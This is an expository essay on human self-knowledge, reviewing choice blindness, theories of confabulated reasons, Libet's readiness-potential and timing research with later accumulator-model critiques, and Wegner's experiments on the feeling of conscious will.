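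The results for faces are harder to interpret. Participants later failed to identify about 70 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, which suggests they had not noticed them. But they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had complained about aloud a few minutes earlier, so they may have noticed some of the unmentioned swaps too and then forgotten them.

Pupils widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, participants' pupils were wider after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not the participant mentioned the swap. Grassi and colleagues regard this as evidence that participants had noticed. An earlier team found a similar effect and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Pupil widening alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, because the body can react to something a person is unaware of. In the face experiment, pupils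 widened even after swaps that people neither mentioned nor identified later.

Choice blindness also seems weakest when people know or care about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children caught about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and another in which people caught nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People are also more likely to catch a reversed answer on a subject they feel strongly about, but offering participants a better chance in a prize draw made no detectable difference.

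### Trusting the experimenter over one's memory

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested whether participants' silence about a switched choice depends on what they think of the people running the study. Students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking one of several buttons, including one to say they had chosen the other card. Partway through, a fake Windows error appeared and an actor came in to fix it. He acted like an expert for some students and admitted to others that he didn't really know what to do.

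Before the error, the groups reported swaps at similar rates. Afterward, 12 of the 27 students who had met the incompetent technician reported the next swap, compared with 3 of the 26 who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Two further experiments, in which participants heard or read about the researchers' competence beforehand, also found a difference that appeared on the first swap and then faded.

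The clumsy technician can't have improved the students' memory of a face, but he may have made them watch more closely or made them more willing to believe that a mistake was someone else's. The further experiments give some support to the second explanation, since participants who doubted the researchers were also slightly more likely to report a swap when there had been none.

A simple calculation shows how much such trust could matter. Suppose a participant has a feeling of "that's not the one" after 90 per cent of swaps, but also after 5 per cent of ordinary trials, because faces are easy to confuse. If she thinks that experimenters hand over the wrong picture once in a thousand trials, the probability that her feeling is right is:

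P(swap, given the feeling) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

She would be sensible to ignore the feeling. If the experimenter seems incompetent and she expects a mistake once in 20 trials, the probability rises to 49 per cent. It rises almost as far, to 47 per cent, if she still trusts the experimenter but the pictures are so distinctive that she has the feeling by mistake only once in a thousand trials. This would explain why both the technician and the colour photographs made such a difference.

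On this account, whether a participant knew about the swap may have no clear answer. A participant who briefly felt doubt and dismissed it did not know that there had been a swap, but she had some memory of her choice and gave more weight to the card in front of her.

But trust can't be the whole explanation. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues tested this online in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (2022), and people still accepted some outcomes they had not chosen. Someone asked to report swaps has no reason to keep quiet out of politeness or to assume that a swap is none of her business, so this is the best evidence that people sometimes really don't know the outcome isn't the one they chose. Like Marchant's team,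 Vogel and colleagues propose that people weigh signs of a mismatch against their belief that the feedback is reliable. Instructions can change that belief, but they don't help a participant who never formed a memory of her choice.

A participant who misses a swap may lack a memory of the picture she chose rather than insight into her preferences. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which participants detected 80 per cent of swaps after an interview designed to help them describe how they had chosen, and 33 per cent without it. Apparently, at least some of the people who fail these tests could have passed with help.

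### Why people make up reasons

None of this explains why people who don't know why they did something give a reason instead of saying they don't know. The psychologist Max Coltheart suggests that confabulation results from a general drive to find causes. Not knowing why something happened is uncomfortable, and any plausible answer brings relief. Gazzaniga's interpreter is a similar idea, and P.S. is a natural example of it.

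The difficulty is that people rarely offer mere causes. Keeling points out that participants who defended a reversed moral opinion gave motivating reasons, rather than saying that their parents had drummed it into them. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, adds that when Nisbett and Wilson suggested a cause to their shoppers, the position of the stockings, the shoppers dismissed it. This second objection is weaker, since someone looking for causes can also reject one that seems absurd.

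Keeling argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to know their reasons and give them when asked. If you believe that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and someone asks why, you are supposed to give a reason, such as having read it on a reliable website. Answering "no reason" or describing how your brain processed the words on the screen would invite criticism. When people have no reason to give, this wish leads them to overrate any sign that they had one and to overlook signs that they didn't. A shopper, for instance, might ignore the fact that the stockings look the same to her.

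Keeling thinks this explains why people cite motivating reasons, why they do so even when nobody is listening, and why they do it more when explaining themselves than when explaining others. The evidence for the last two is thin. In the studies of private confabulation, experimenters asked people to write down their reasons and promised that no one would read them, so participants may have been following instructions. Keeling acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people invent reasons more readily for themselves. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the close match Nisbett and Bellows found between strangers' guesses and participants' own accounts.

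According to Bergamaschi Ganapini, people who confabulate are mainly arguing that their attitude is justified, rather than reporting where it came from. Her account draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that convince others. One of her examples is a man with damaged memory who had been married for over 30 years but said it had been about four months. When someone pointed out that he had four grown-up children, he said they were adopted. He was answering an objection to his belief, and can't have meant that the adoption had caused him to hold it.

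She also discusses an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a harmless, secret act of incest between siblings. When shown that their reasons did not apply to the story, many dropped those reasons and looked for others without changing their verdict. This would be odd if they were reporting how they had reached the verdict. If someone had reached hers because of a mistaken belief about inbreeding, that would still be how she had reached it, even after she learned that the siblings had used contraception.

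Her account fits the spoken evidence best. On its face, P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed defended the shovel as a good match for the claw. The participants who knowingly explained pictures they had not chosen also show how easily people can argue for a choice they don't believe they made. But those participants undermine her claim that choice blindness shows people would sooner make up an argument than question whether they made the choice, since many of Grassi's participants did question it silently. Keeling's private confabulators are a smaller problem, because a habit of arguing that evolved for an audience could easily persist without one.

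The accounts may each be right about some cases, partly because "why did you do that?" can be a request for an explanation or a demand for a justification. If the driver at the red light takes it as a demand for a justification, she says "a van was close behind me" to mean that driving on was reasonable. It may have been reasonable even if the van had no effect on her decision. An officer who takes her answer as an explanation may conclude that she lacks self-knowledge, when she was justifying what she did.

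In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) argues that confabulation has benefits as well as drawbacks. The explanation lacks proper support and often leads to further unsupported beliefs, for example that one of several identical pairs of stockings was brighter than the rest. But according to Bortolotti, confabulating also helps people see themselves as competent and fairly consistent agents, which keeps them motivated, and stating a reason lets others challenge it. Bortolotti doubts that saying "I don't know" would invite more useful comments, because listeners may take it to mean that the choice was random, which would end the conversation.

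The argument that confabulating improves motivation relies largely on research into self-enhancement and confidence in one's abilities, rather than on comparisons between people who confabulate and people who admit ignorance. The studies of preference change suggest a more direct effect. If someone defends a reversed answer about a tax and finds her own argument convincing, she may later vote because of it. The argument will then be her reason for voting, although she first gave it to explain an opinion she did not hold.

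## The clock that timed the decision to move

The driver at the red light also told the officer when she decided. Nobody asked the stocking shoppers or the people with swapped photographs when they made their choices, so we can't judge claims like hers from their mistakes. In the early 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to time a very simple decision, when to flick a wrist, and compared their answers with electrical recordings from the scalp.

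He used a signal that Kornhuber and Deecke had described in 1965. When people move at a moment of their own choosing, a slow electrical change called the readiness potential appears at the top of the head, up to a second or more before the movement. Researchers detect it by lining up dozens of recordings at the instant the muscle becomes active and averaging them, so that activity unrelated to the movement cancels out. If conscious decisions start people's movements, the decision should come before the readiness potential or at the same time.

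Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, reported data from five students. A trial went like this:

1. The student sat back in a chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen. A spot of light circled its edge every 2.56 seconds, so each of the 60 "seconds" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms).
2. After one full turn of the spot, the student flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it. In most sessions the instructions were to let the urge appear on its own, without planning when to act.
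3. Electrodes on the forearm registered the start of muscle activity, which counted as time zero.
4. A few seconds later the student reported where the spot had been at the first awareness of wanting to move. This is the W time.

Each average combined 40 trials. In separate series, students reported when they became aware of actually moving, or kept still and reported when they felt a faint electric pulse on the hand. The experimenters knew the true time of the pulse, so they could measure the error in the students' reports of it.

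| Event | Average time |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, some movements roughly planned | about 1,000 ms before the muscle |
| Readiness potential begins, all movements spontaneous | about 550 ms before the muscle |
| Reported awareness of wanting to move (W) | about 200 ms before the muscle |
| Reported awareness of moving | about 85 ms before the muscle |
| Reported awareness of the pulse | about 50 ms before the pulse |

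Students dated the pulse 50 ms too early, so Libet and colleagues suggested correcting W from 200 ms to 150 ms before the movement. The gap between the start of the readiness potential and W was large with or without the correction. The readiness potential began before the average W time in all 37 series.

### An unconscious start and a conscious veto

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. In one passage they wrote more cautiously that the brain decides to initiate "or, at the least, prepare to initiate" the act. The cautious version is much weaker, since a sprinter crouching in the blocks is preparing to run but hasn't started. The stronger version became famous. Wegner drew on it for his view that people merely infer that their thoughts cause their actions, and popular writers took it to show that nobody has free will.

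Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, argued that a person can still consciously veto an act that the brain has already begun. W comes before the movement, and his students said they had sometimes felt an urge and suppressed it. He estimated that a person has about 100 ms to veto the act. Awareness comes 150 ms before muscle activity, but nothing can stop the movement in the last 50 ms, when the motor cortex is already activating the spinal nerve cells.

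The evidence for the veto is thin. The computer stored a recording only when the muscle became active, so it kept no record of suppressed urges. Libet did show that people could cancel a movement 100 to 200 ms before a time fixed in advance, and that a large readiness potential preceded the cancelled movement. But those people had agreed beforehand when to move, so they had no spontaneous urge to veto.

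Libet held that people are not responsible for a choice that develops unconsciously, so the veto can preserve responsibility only if it does not also develop unconsciously. But his own earlier experiments suggested that awareness of anything takes about half a second of brain activity, five times as long as the time available for the veto. He answered that awareness of the veto may need this preparation while the decision to veto does not, and that no experiment rules this out. He was right that none does, but none supports the idea either, and he gave no independent reason to treat the veto differently from the urge.

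The 1983 paper explicitly left out acts that follow deliberation. By 1999 Libet was willing to extend the result to voluntary acts in general. He pointed out that students who had roughly planned when to move still gave W times of about 200 ms. He also compared his wrist flicks to Millikan's measurement of the charge on a single electron, which turned out to hold for all electrons. But electrons are identical, and it's not obvious that flicking a wrist for no reason is much like resigning from a job.

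### How well people can read the clock

In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because the times he recorded for stars crossing a line in the telescope differed from the Astronomer Royal's. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that even trained observers make such errors, each in a characteristic way. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) tell this story in *Decoding time from space*, a review of Libet's clock, which descends from a device that Wilhelm Wundt used in the nineteenth century to study how attention distorts timing.

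When people time a sound with the clock, researchers can measure their errors. In one experiment that Han and colleagues discuss, average errors ranged from 40 ms early for one participant to 33 ms late for another, and a single participant's answers typically varied by about 111 ms from trial to trial. Across experiments, group averages have ranged from 166 ms early to 95 ms late. The dial's design also affects W, which moves closer to the keypress when the pointer is faster or the markings are sparser.

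An intention has no independently known time, so nobody can measure the error in the same way. Libet's correction assumes that people become aware of an urge exactly as quickly as a pulse on the skin. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the whole experiment that shows how much depends on this assumption. Its participants gave W times about 105 ms later than Libet's students had, or roughly 100 ms before the movement. They also dated the skin pulse 193 ms later than his students had, nearly 150 ms after it occurred. Libet's correction would therefore move their W back to about 245 ms before the movement, whereas it had moved his students' W forward to 150 ms before. The replicators suspected that the difference came from training, since Libet had told his students how accurately they were timing the pulses.

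In another experiment, participants reported making 10 to 15 per cent of their decisions after the keypress. Han and colleagues call such answers implausible and take them as clear evidence that people can't time decisions accurately with the clock. But some of the answers may be more reasonable than they seem. Three of Libet's five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them, with no urge beforehand, and someone who is surprised in this way but has to name a time might well name a late one.

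These errors ruin the veto calculation, which depends on a margin of 100 ms. They are less useful to someone who wants to argue that the conscious decision comes before the readiness potential. In the studies that Triggiani and colleagues describe, the average W ranges from 74 to 355 ms before the movement, and even the earliest of these is well after Libet's readiness potentials began, at 550 ms before it. Unless people are much worse at timing intentions than sounds, the readiness potential begins before the awareness they report, though this doesn't settle whether it is the start of a decision.

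### A ramp made by averaging

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed that nothing in particular happens when the readiness potential begins. In their model, the instruction to move at some point in the next several seconds gives the motor system a weak, steady push. Activity in the system also fluctuates at random, and the person moves when push and fluctuations together happen to reach a threshold. At each small step of time dt, the activity x changes by:

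change in x = (I − kx) × dt + c × √dt × ξ

I is the steady push, k is a leak that drains activity away faster the higher it gets, c sets the size of the noise, and ξ is a new random number at each step. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) uses the values from the 2012 paper: I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, with time in seconds. Without noise, x would settle at I/k = 0.22, below the threshold, so the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around that level, typically by about 0.1 in either direction, and eventually crosses the threshold.

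A crude version is simple enough to run by hand. Each step lasts half a second, and ξ is either +1 or −1, so the noise adds or subtracts 0.071. The decimals of pi (1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and so on) determine the signs, with +1 for an odd digit and −1 for an even one. Activity starts at 0. The first digit is odd, so x rises to 0.055 + 0.071 = 0.126. The second is even, so x falls to 0.126 + 0.0235 − 0.071 = 0.0785. Whenever x passes 0.298, the imaginary person moves, and the next run starts from 0 with the next digit. The first 40 decimals produce four movements, after 2.5, 4, 8.5 and 5 seconds. The table aligns the runs at the moment of crossing, as Libet aligned his recordings at the movement.

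| Run | 2.5 s before | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The average climbs steadily for two and a half seconds, although the digits of pi have no upward trend. In the shorter runs, part of the climb is activity rising from its starting point of zero, but Run 3 was long past that stage. Two seconds into Run 3, activity had reached 0.24, but it then sank back to about zero without leading to a movement. The table omits this rise because, like Libet's recordings, it counts back only from movements that happened.

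In 1983 Libet and his colleagues discussed a similar random-walk model and replied that some consistent bias would still have to begin at the onset of the readiness potential. The four runs show a ramp without any such bias. The last two digits before the crossing were odd in each run only because a run ends when upward pushes pile up.

If the model is right, the threshold crossing is the best candidate for the brain's decision to move now. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* gives Schurger's estimate that the crossing happens roughly 150 ms before the movement, close to when people say they become aware of deciding. The 350 ms lag between decision and awareness, on which Libet's whole inference depends, would then mostly disappear.

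Because the model assumes that activity drifts up and down all the time, it also predicts that people will press a button faster after an unexpected signal if their activity is already near the threshold. In a second experiment, Schurger and colleagues confirmed that a slow drift like the readiness potential preceded fast responses, even though the participants could not have known that the signal was coming.

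Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that the evidence for the accumulator model is indirect, because other models produce the same ramp and the same waiting times. In one of these, activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies from trial to trial. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared movements that people made at a time of their own choosing with the same movements made on instruction. Before the self-initiated movements, brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. An accumulator also produces some convergence, as the last columns of the table show, so this result doesn't refute the model, but noise may not be the full explanation.

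### Interrupting people before they move

People give clock reports after they move, which may distort the reports. In 2008 Matsuhashi and Hallett tried interrupting people instead. Participants moved when they liked, but if they heard a tone while already preparing to move, they had to cancel the movement. The timing of the tones that prevented movements suggested that intentions began one to two seconds before movement, far earlier than W and about as early as the readiness potential. Matsuhashi and Hallett suggested that people pass through a stage in which they would report an intention if asked but don't notice it unprompted.

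Two later experiments seemed to tie this stage to the readiness potential. In 2019 Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues found a similar drift before tones after which people reported that they had been preparing to move, and none before the other tones. In 2020 Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect readiness potentials in real time, and people reported preparing more often when the computer had detected one. The signal therefore looked like the beginning of an intention that people could have reported.

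Gavenas and colleagues suspected a flaw in the 2019 study, in which participants who were preparing to move when the tone sounded had to move immediately. Some of those movements may have been reports of preparing, but others may have been movements already too far along to stop, and everyone agrees that a readiness potential comes before those. The researchers therefore told their 24 participants to stop at the tone no matter what, and then asked whether they had been preparing. Participants said yes after 27 per cent of the tones, no after 40 per cent and unsure after 9 per cent. After the remaining 24 per cent, they still pressed the button within 200 ms.

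A readiness potential preceded the presses that people failed to stop. There was no detectable difference between "yes" and "no" trials, and the data were about 11 times as likely if no difference existed as if one did (Bayes factor 0.091). When Gavenas and colleagues deliberately mixed the unstoppable presses in with the "yes" trials, the drift came back. In 2023 Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues also separated answers from unstoppable presses, by having people answer with the other hand, and their earlier result disappeared too.

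The 200 ms cut-off comes from earlier work on the point of no return for self-initiated movements, and it poses a problem for Libet's veto. If people can't stop a movement in the last 200 ms before it starts, they notice the urge too late to suppress it when they notice it only 150 ms ahead. But people probably need longer to stop when they have to hear a tone first than when they stop unprompted, so the two figures don't strictly conflict.

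Participants were more likely to answer "yes" the longer a trial had lasted, so they weren't just guessing. Gavenas and colleagues offer two explanations for the answers. One is that the tone makes people check which way their motor activity is heading. In the accumulator model, the direction of the next change depends mostly on fresh noise, so it has almost nothing to do with the activity before the tone. Of the models they simulated, only a random accumulator combined with this kind of checking matched the recordings. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) had proposed a version with slower, more brain-like noise, but that version wrongly predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" trials.

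The researchers think the other explanation, that people rely on a different signal, is more likely. Certain rhythms over the motor cortex weaken before movements, and they were slightly weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. A standard significance test supported a difference (p = 0.004), but the Bayes factor of 0.71 was inconclusive, and participants averaged only about 20 "yes" trials each.

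In *Tuning into the brain* (2025), a research group reanalysed five of its own probe and timing experiments together and reached a different view of the readiness potential. They think it is one of the last stages of processing before a movement, and that people draw on it when they report an intention. In some experiments it may even trigger the report. This view fits the 2025 probe study better than it first appears to, if people use the late part of the signal, just before the movement becomes unstoppable. It also implies that a W time may be a judgement people form from whatever signs of movement they can detect, partly because an experimenter has asked for one, whereas Libet treated it as a reading of when an intention entered awareness.

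EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will* (2025) reports a close match between reported intention and the firing of single nerve cells. The participant was a paralysed person whose implant recorded from the primary motor cortex and triggered electrical stimulation of the hand muscles. This let the researchers separate the intention, the movement and its effect, which isn't possible in healthy people. Cells in the motor cortex fired at about the time the participant reported intending to move, and the strength of the firing varied from trial to trial with the timing of the report. The participant also perceived intention and movement as closer together than they were, a distortion that would make W times too late. The study had only one participant, whose brain controlled the hand by an unusual route. Still, because the motor cortex sends commands to the muscles, the match fits the idea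 that people's reports draw on late signals.

All these people pressed a button, or tried to move a hand, only because someone had asked them to. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, studied actions that served a goal. In two experiments, 51 touch-typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Between words, a tone sometimes interrupted them, and they reported whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. Because the interruption prevented the action, the researchers estimated from uninterrupted intervals when the word would have come. On that estimate, conscious intention appeared more than a second before typing. Activity like the readiness potential was stronger before "yes" answers, and by the time of those answers it had shifted to the side of the brain that controls the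 hand for the word's first letter.

This appears to contradict the finding of Gavenas and colleagues. Some of the "yes" answers may have come when typing was already unstoppable. Huang and colleagues excluded the few cases in which people typed the word instead of an answer, but participants typed their answers and never had to hold still, so there was no clean test for movements that could no longer be stopped. Alternatively, the tasks may measure different things. A typist who has just thought of "zebra" knows what she is about to do, whereas a student waiting to press a space bar has known what he will do since the instructions and can only report when he is about to do it.

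### Urges, intentions and plans

The philosopher Alfred Mele has long argued that Libet conflated several mental states. In his review with Triggiani and colleagues, an urge or a want inclines a person to do something, while an intention means she has settled on doing it. Someone can want to go to two parties in different cities on the same night, but once she intends to go to one of them, she starts booking travel. Intentions can be proximal, to do something now, or distal, to do it later.

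Libet's instructions treated wanting, an urge, an intention and a decision as interchangeable. Mele's terms allow a quite different description of the experiment. The students consciously formed a distal intention to flick their wrists when they agreed to take part, long before any readiness potential. According to *The performance of mind*, a paper from January 2026, people had already decided to move, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late. They then waited for an urge, as instructed. The readiness potential may reflect the build-up of that urge, and urges can be expected to begin unconsciously, especially in people told to let one appear by itself. After the urge reached awareness, a proximal intention to flick now could still have followed and started the movement. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that Mele checked this against research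 on reaction times and found that 200 ms is enough time for it to happen.

That last step is weaker than the rest. It shows that a conscious intention could have started the movement, but there is no evidence that one did. Mele's 200 ms figure also relies on the same unreliable clock as Libet's veto. The point about the earlier plan doesn't depend on the clock.

If the readiness potential reflects picking a moment for no reason, it should shrink when people have reasons to weigh. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones that had real consequences. Arbitrary choices, whether easy or hard, showed a clear readiness potential in the last half-second before movement, while deliberate choices showed no significant one. The Bayes factors for the deliberate choices were 0.47 and 0.97, which is inconclusive,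 so the study doesn't show that the signal was absent. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of choice was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of about 309. That difference undercuts Libet's comparison with the electron, because the signal he measured varies with the kind of decision.

### Responsibility for planned acts

Libet's result is most worrying for impulsive acts. Suppose a man in a queue shoves the person in front. If the shove began unconsciously and he became aware of the urge only 150 ms before he moved, he had little or no chance to stop. On Libet's view, whether he is to blame depends on that chance, and we can't learn from the experiments how big it was. But the man was reacting to someone pushing in, and Libet noted that no readiness potential precedes a quick reaction to an unexpected stimulus, so his measurements don't apply directly to the shove. They don't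 apply directly to the driver at the amber light either, though the research on the clock does bear on her report of when she decided. At 50 kilometres an hour, an error of 200 ms in her report misplaces her decision by nearly three metres. Even if she is honest, an officer shouldn't rely on her word to establish whether she decided just before or just after reaching the stop line.

When an act is planned, Libet's method can time only the final movement. Suppose an accountant decides on Monday to steal from a client, writes a false invoice on Tuesday and clicks "pay" on Wednesday morning. If random activity in her motor system made her click at seven seconds past ten instead of nine seconds past, that would explain the two-second difference but not why she had a false invoice to pay. Without that fluctuation, she would have clicked a moment later. People blame her for the theft, which she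 had decided on two days earlier and could have called off at any time before the click.

Monday's decision probably had an unconscious beginning too, as a sceptic can point out, since some brain activity precedes every thought. But no one has timed a decision like that one, and it may not have happened at a single moment. More importantly, the order of events would not show whether she was responding to reasons. The earlier brain activity might have been her weighing the money against the risk of prison, partly outside awareness. If so, on a reasons-responsive view of control, she can be fully responsible even if she became aware of her decision late. Her control would be in doubt if the activity involved no such weighing, however accurately she had dated the decision.

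## Feeling in control of another's movement and not of one's own

People are sometimes wrong about whether they did something at all. This is harder to imagine than the driver being wrong about why she drove through the light or when she decided to. Some people feel they controlled a movement that someone else made, and others don't feel they controlled a movement of their own. At Victorian séances, groups rested their hands on a table and waited for spirits to move it, and often it moved. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) recounts how the physicist Michael Faraday studied this in 1853 and found that the sitters were pushing the table themselves without any sense of doing so.

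Daniel Wegner thought such cases revealed how the ordinary feeling of doing something arises. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people notice a thought and an action and infer that one caused the other, rather than sensing the causation itself. Someone watching billiards similarly infers that the white ball set the red one moving. Wegner called the resulting feeling conscious will.

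Suppose you are in a park on a windless day, looking at a branch. You get the idea that it is about to move, and it does. After this has happened twice, you would probably start to feel that you were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think people are in much the same position with their own limbs, and that the feeling depends on three conditions:

- Priority. The thought has to come before the act, but not long before. A woman who thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets the idea and does it days later would not feel that she had willed it. Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the limit is about three seconds, which is how long attention tends to stay put, or at most about 30, which is how long people can hold something in mind without rehearsing it.
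- Consistency. The thought has to fit the act. A weight on a chain can seem to swing by itself, because moving the hand one way sends the weight the other way, and the holder can't match what she sees to anything she meant to do. It still tends to swing as she expects, especially if she is trying to prevent it.
- Exclusivity. There must be no visible rival cause. A person under hypnosis thinks of her arm rising, and it rises, but the hypnotist spoke first and so looks like the cause.

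The inference could be wrong even when all three conditions hold, because unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the act, with no causal link between the two. Wegner and Wheatley thought Libet's timing results were compatible with this. They also cited a 1992 experiment in which people chose which index finger to move while a magnetic pulse stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain. Participants tended to move the finger on the opposite side, particularly when they responded quickly, but still felt that they were choosing freely. This is closer to the stocking study than to the séance, because participants moved their own fingers and were unaware only of an influence on their choice.

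### Stopping on the swan

If Wegner and Wheatley are right, giving someone the right thought at the right moment should make her feel that she did something another person did. They tested this on 51 students at the University of Virginia. Each student sat across a small table from a confederate, who was working for the experimenters but posed as another student. Both put their fingertips on a board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*. A trial went like this:

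1. The pair kept the cursor moving for about 30 seconds.
2. The student heard ten seconds of music through headphones, which was the cue to bring the cursor to a stop.
3. At some point the student also heard a word, such as "swan". The experimenters described the words as a mild distraction and led the student to believe that the partner was hearing different ones.
4. The student marked a line to show how far he or she had intended the stop. One end of the line read "I allowed the stop to happen" and the other "I intended to make the stop". The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

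The confederate was really listening to instructions, which on most trials were to let the student decide where to stop. On four trials, the confederate had to steer to a particular toy and stop on it at the end of a countdown. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the forced stop, or 1 second after it.

On average, students rated the forced stops at 52, hardly lower than the 56 they gave the stops they were free to make. As predicted, ratings were higher when the student heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, reports that they rose from about 45 to about 60. A test for ratings that rise and then fall across the four timings gave F(1,47) = 5.00, p ≈ 0.03.

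This is weak evidence for such a broad theory. The researchers dropped trials in which the confederate couldn't force the stop, for instance because the cursor was too far from the toy, and trials in which the cursor stopped closer to some other toy. This left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each time point, and only eight students had ratings at all four. The ratings of forced stops had a standard deviation of 24. If they varied about as much at each time point, the standard error is roughly four points for each average and roughly six for the difference between two averages. A gap of 15 points is bigger than chance would usually produce, but not by much.

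Dropping the failed trials may also have biased the result. A confederate could presumably force a stop more easily when the student was already heading the same way, so the remaining trials may include many stops that the student helped to make. Wegner and Wheatley anticipated that students might contribute, and checked the free stops for signs of it. Hearing a toy's name evidently didn't draw students' hands to that toy. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy in the picture when the word named it, and 7.83 centimetres from the same toys when the word named something that wasn't in the picture. The difference was well within chance.

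But the students also said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the toy they heard named. A student who has found the swan and feels the board drifting towards it might easily go along with the movement or add a small push. The check on free stops can't detect this, because on those trials nobody else was steering towards the swan.

Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, makes this the main objection to the study. Two people moving one board must keep yielding to each other's pushes, so neither can tell exactly how much of a stop was their own. A rating of 52 may have been a reasonable estimate of how much the student's hand contributed, rather than a report of what a thought had caused. Sharlow, in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, similarly argues that the students had agreed to be joint authors of the movement and misjudged only the size of their share. Reimer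 also cites the philosopher Sven Walter, who points out that even the free stops scored only 56. If students didn't feel they had fully intended the free stops, a similar score for the forced stops can't show that they felt they had fully intended those.

The rating scale causes another problem. Suppose a student spots the swan and is about to stop the board there when her partner does. She can truthfully say that she intended to make the stop. She would be wrong to say that her intention caused it, but the scale didn't measure that. It also gave her no way to say that her partner had made the stop, because even the lowest rating meant that she had "allowed" it.

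Two later experiments looked for the same kind of error with different methods. In a 2004 study by Wegner and colleagues, which Nahmias describes, participants looked in a mirror at another person's arms, positioned to look like their own. They reported more control over the other person's hands when they heard a matching instruction, such as "make the OK sign", just before each movement. The increase was about one point on a seven-point scale, and the average stayed below three, so participants still did not feel that they were moving the hands.

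In a card trick, Pailhès and Kuhn asked 60 people to cut a deck wherever they liked. Half received the card they had cut to. For the other half, the experimenter rearranged the piles so that they received the card that had been on top of the deck from the start, and only two of these 30 worked out what had happened. Across both groups, people rated their control over the card at 47 out of 100. The data were nearly four times as likely if the groups felt equal control as if they felt different amounts. The tricked participants did cut the cards, so they were wrong only about what the cut achieved. The comparison group also had little control, since nobody who cuts a face-down deck knows which card will turn up. Neither this experiment nor the one with the mirror repeats the *I Spy* procedure, so neither makes up for its small number of usable ratings.

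### Helpers who wrote the messages themselves

The opposite error has done more harm. In facilitated communication, a helper holds or braces the hand of someone with a communication disorder while that person types. Wegner and Wheatley report that the content of the messages comes entirely from the helper, yet helpers sincerely come away with a profound sense that they have helped someone else to communicate.

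Wegner and Fuller reproduced a mild form of this error in the laboratory. Students placed their fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, and a confederate's fingers rested on top of theirs. The experimenters asked the students to sense the confederate's "unconscious muscle movements" and press the keys on the confederate's behalf. The students then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States. They believed the confederate heard the questions too, but the confederate heard nothing and made no relevant movements. Students gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they must have been drawing on their own knowledge. Yet they credited the confederate with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers.

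On average, they presumably still credited themselves with the other 63 per cent. They also had good reason to give the confederate some credit, because the experimenters had told them that the confederate was trying to answer. People who accepted swapped photographs had trusted an experimenter in a similar way. Crediting the confederate is consistent with Wegner's theory, in which a plausible rival cause weakens the feeling of will. But the 37 per cent figure doesn't distinguish a weakened feeling from a mistaken belief. A student might have felt clearly that she was pressing the key and then reasoned that the confederate must have nudged her.

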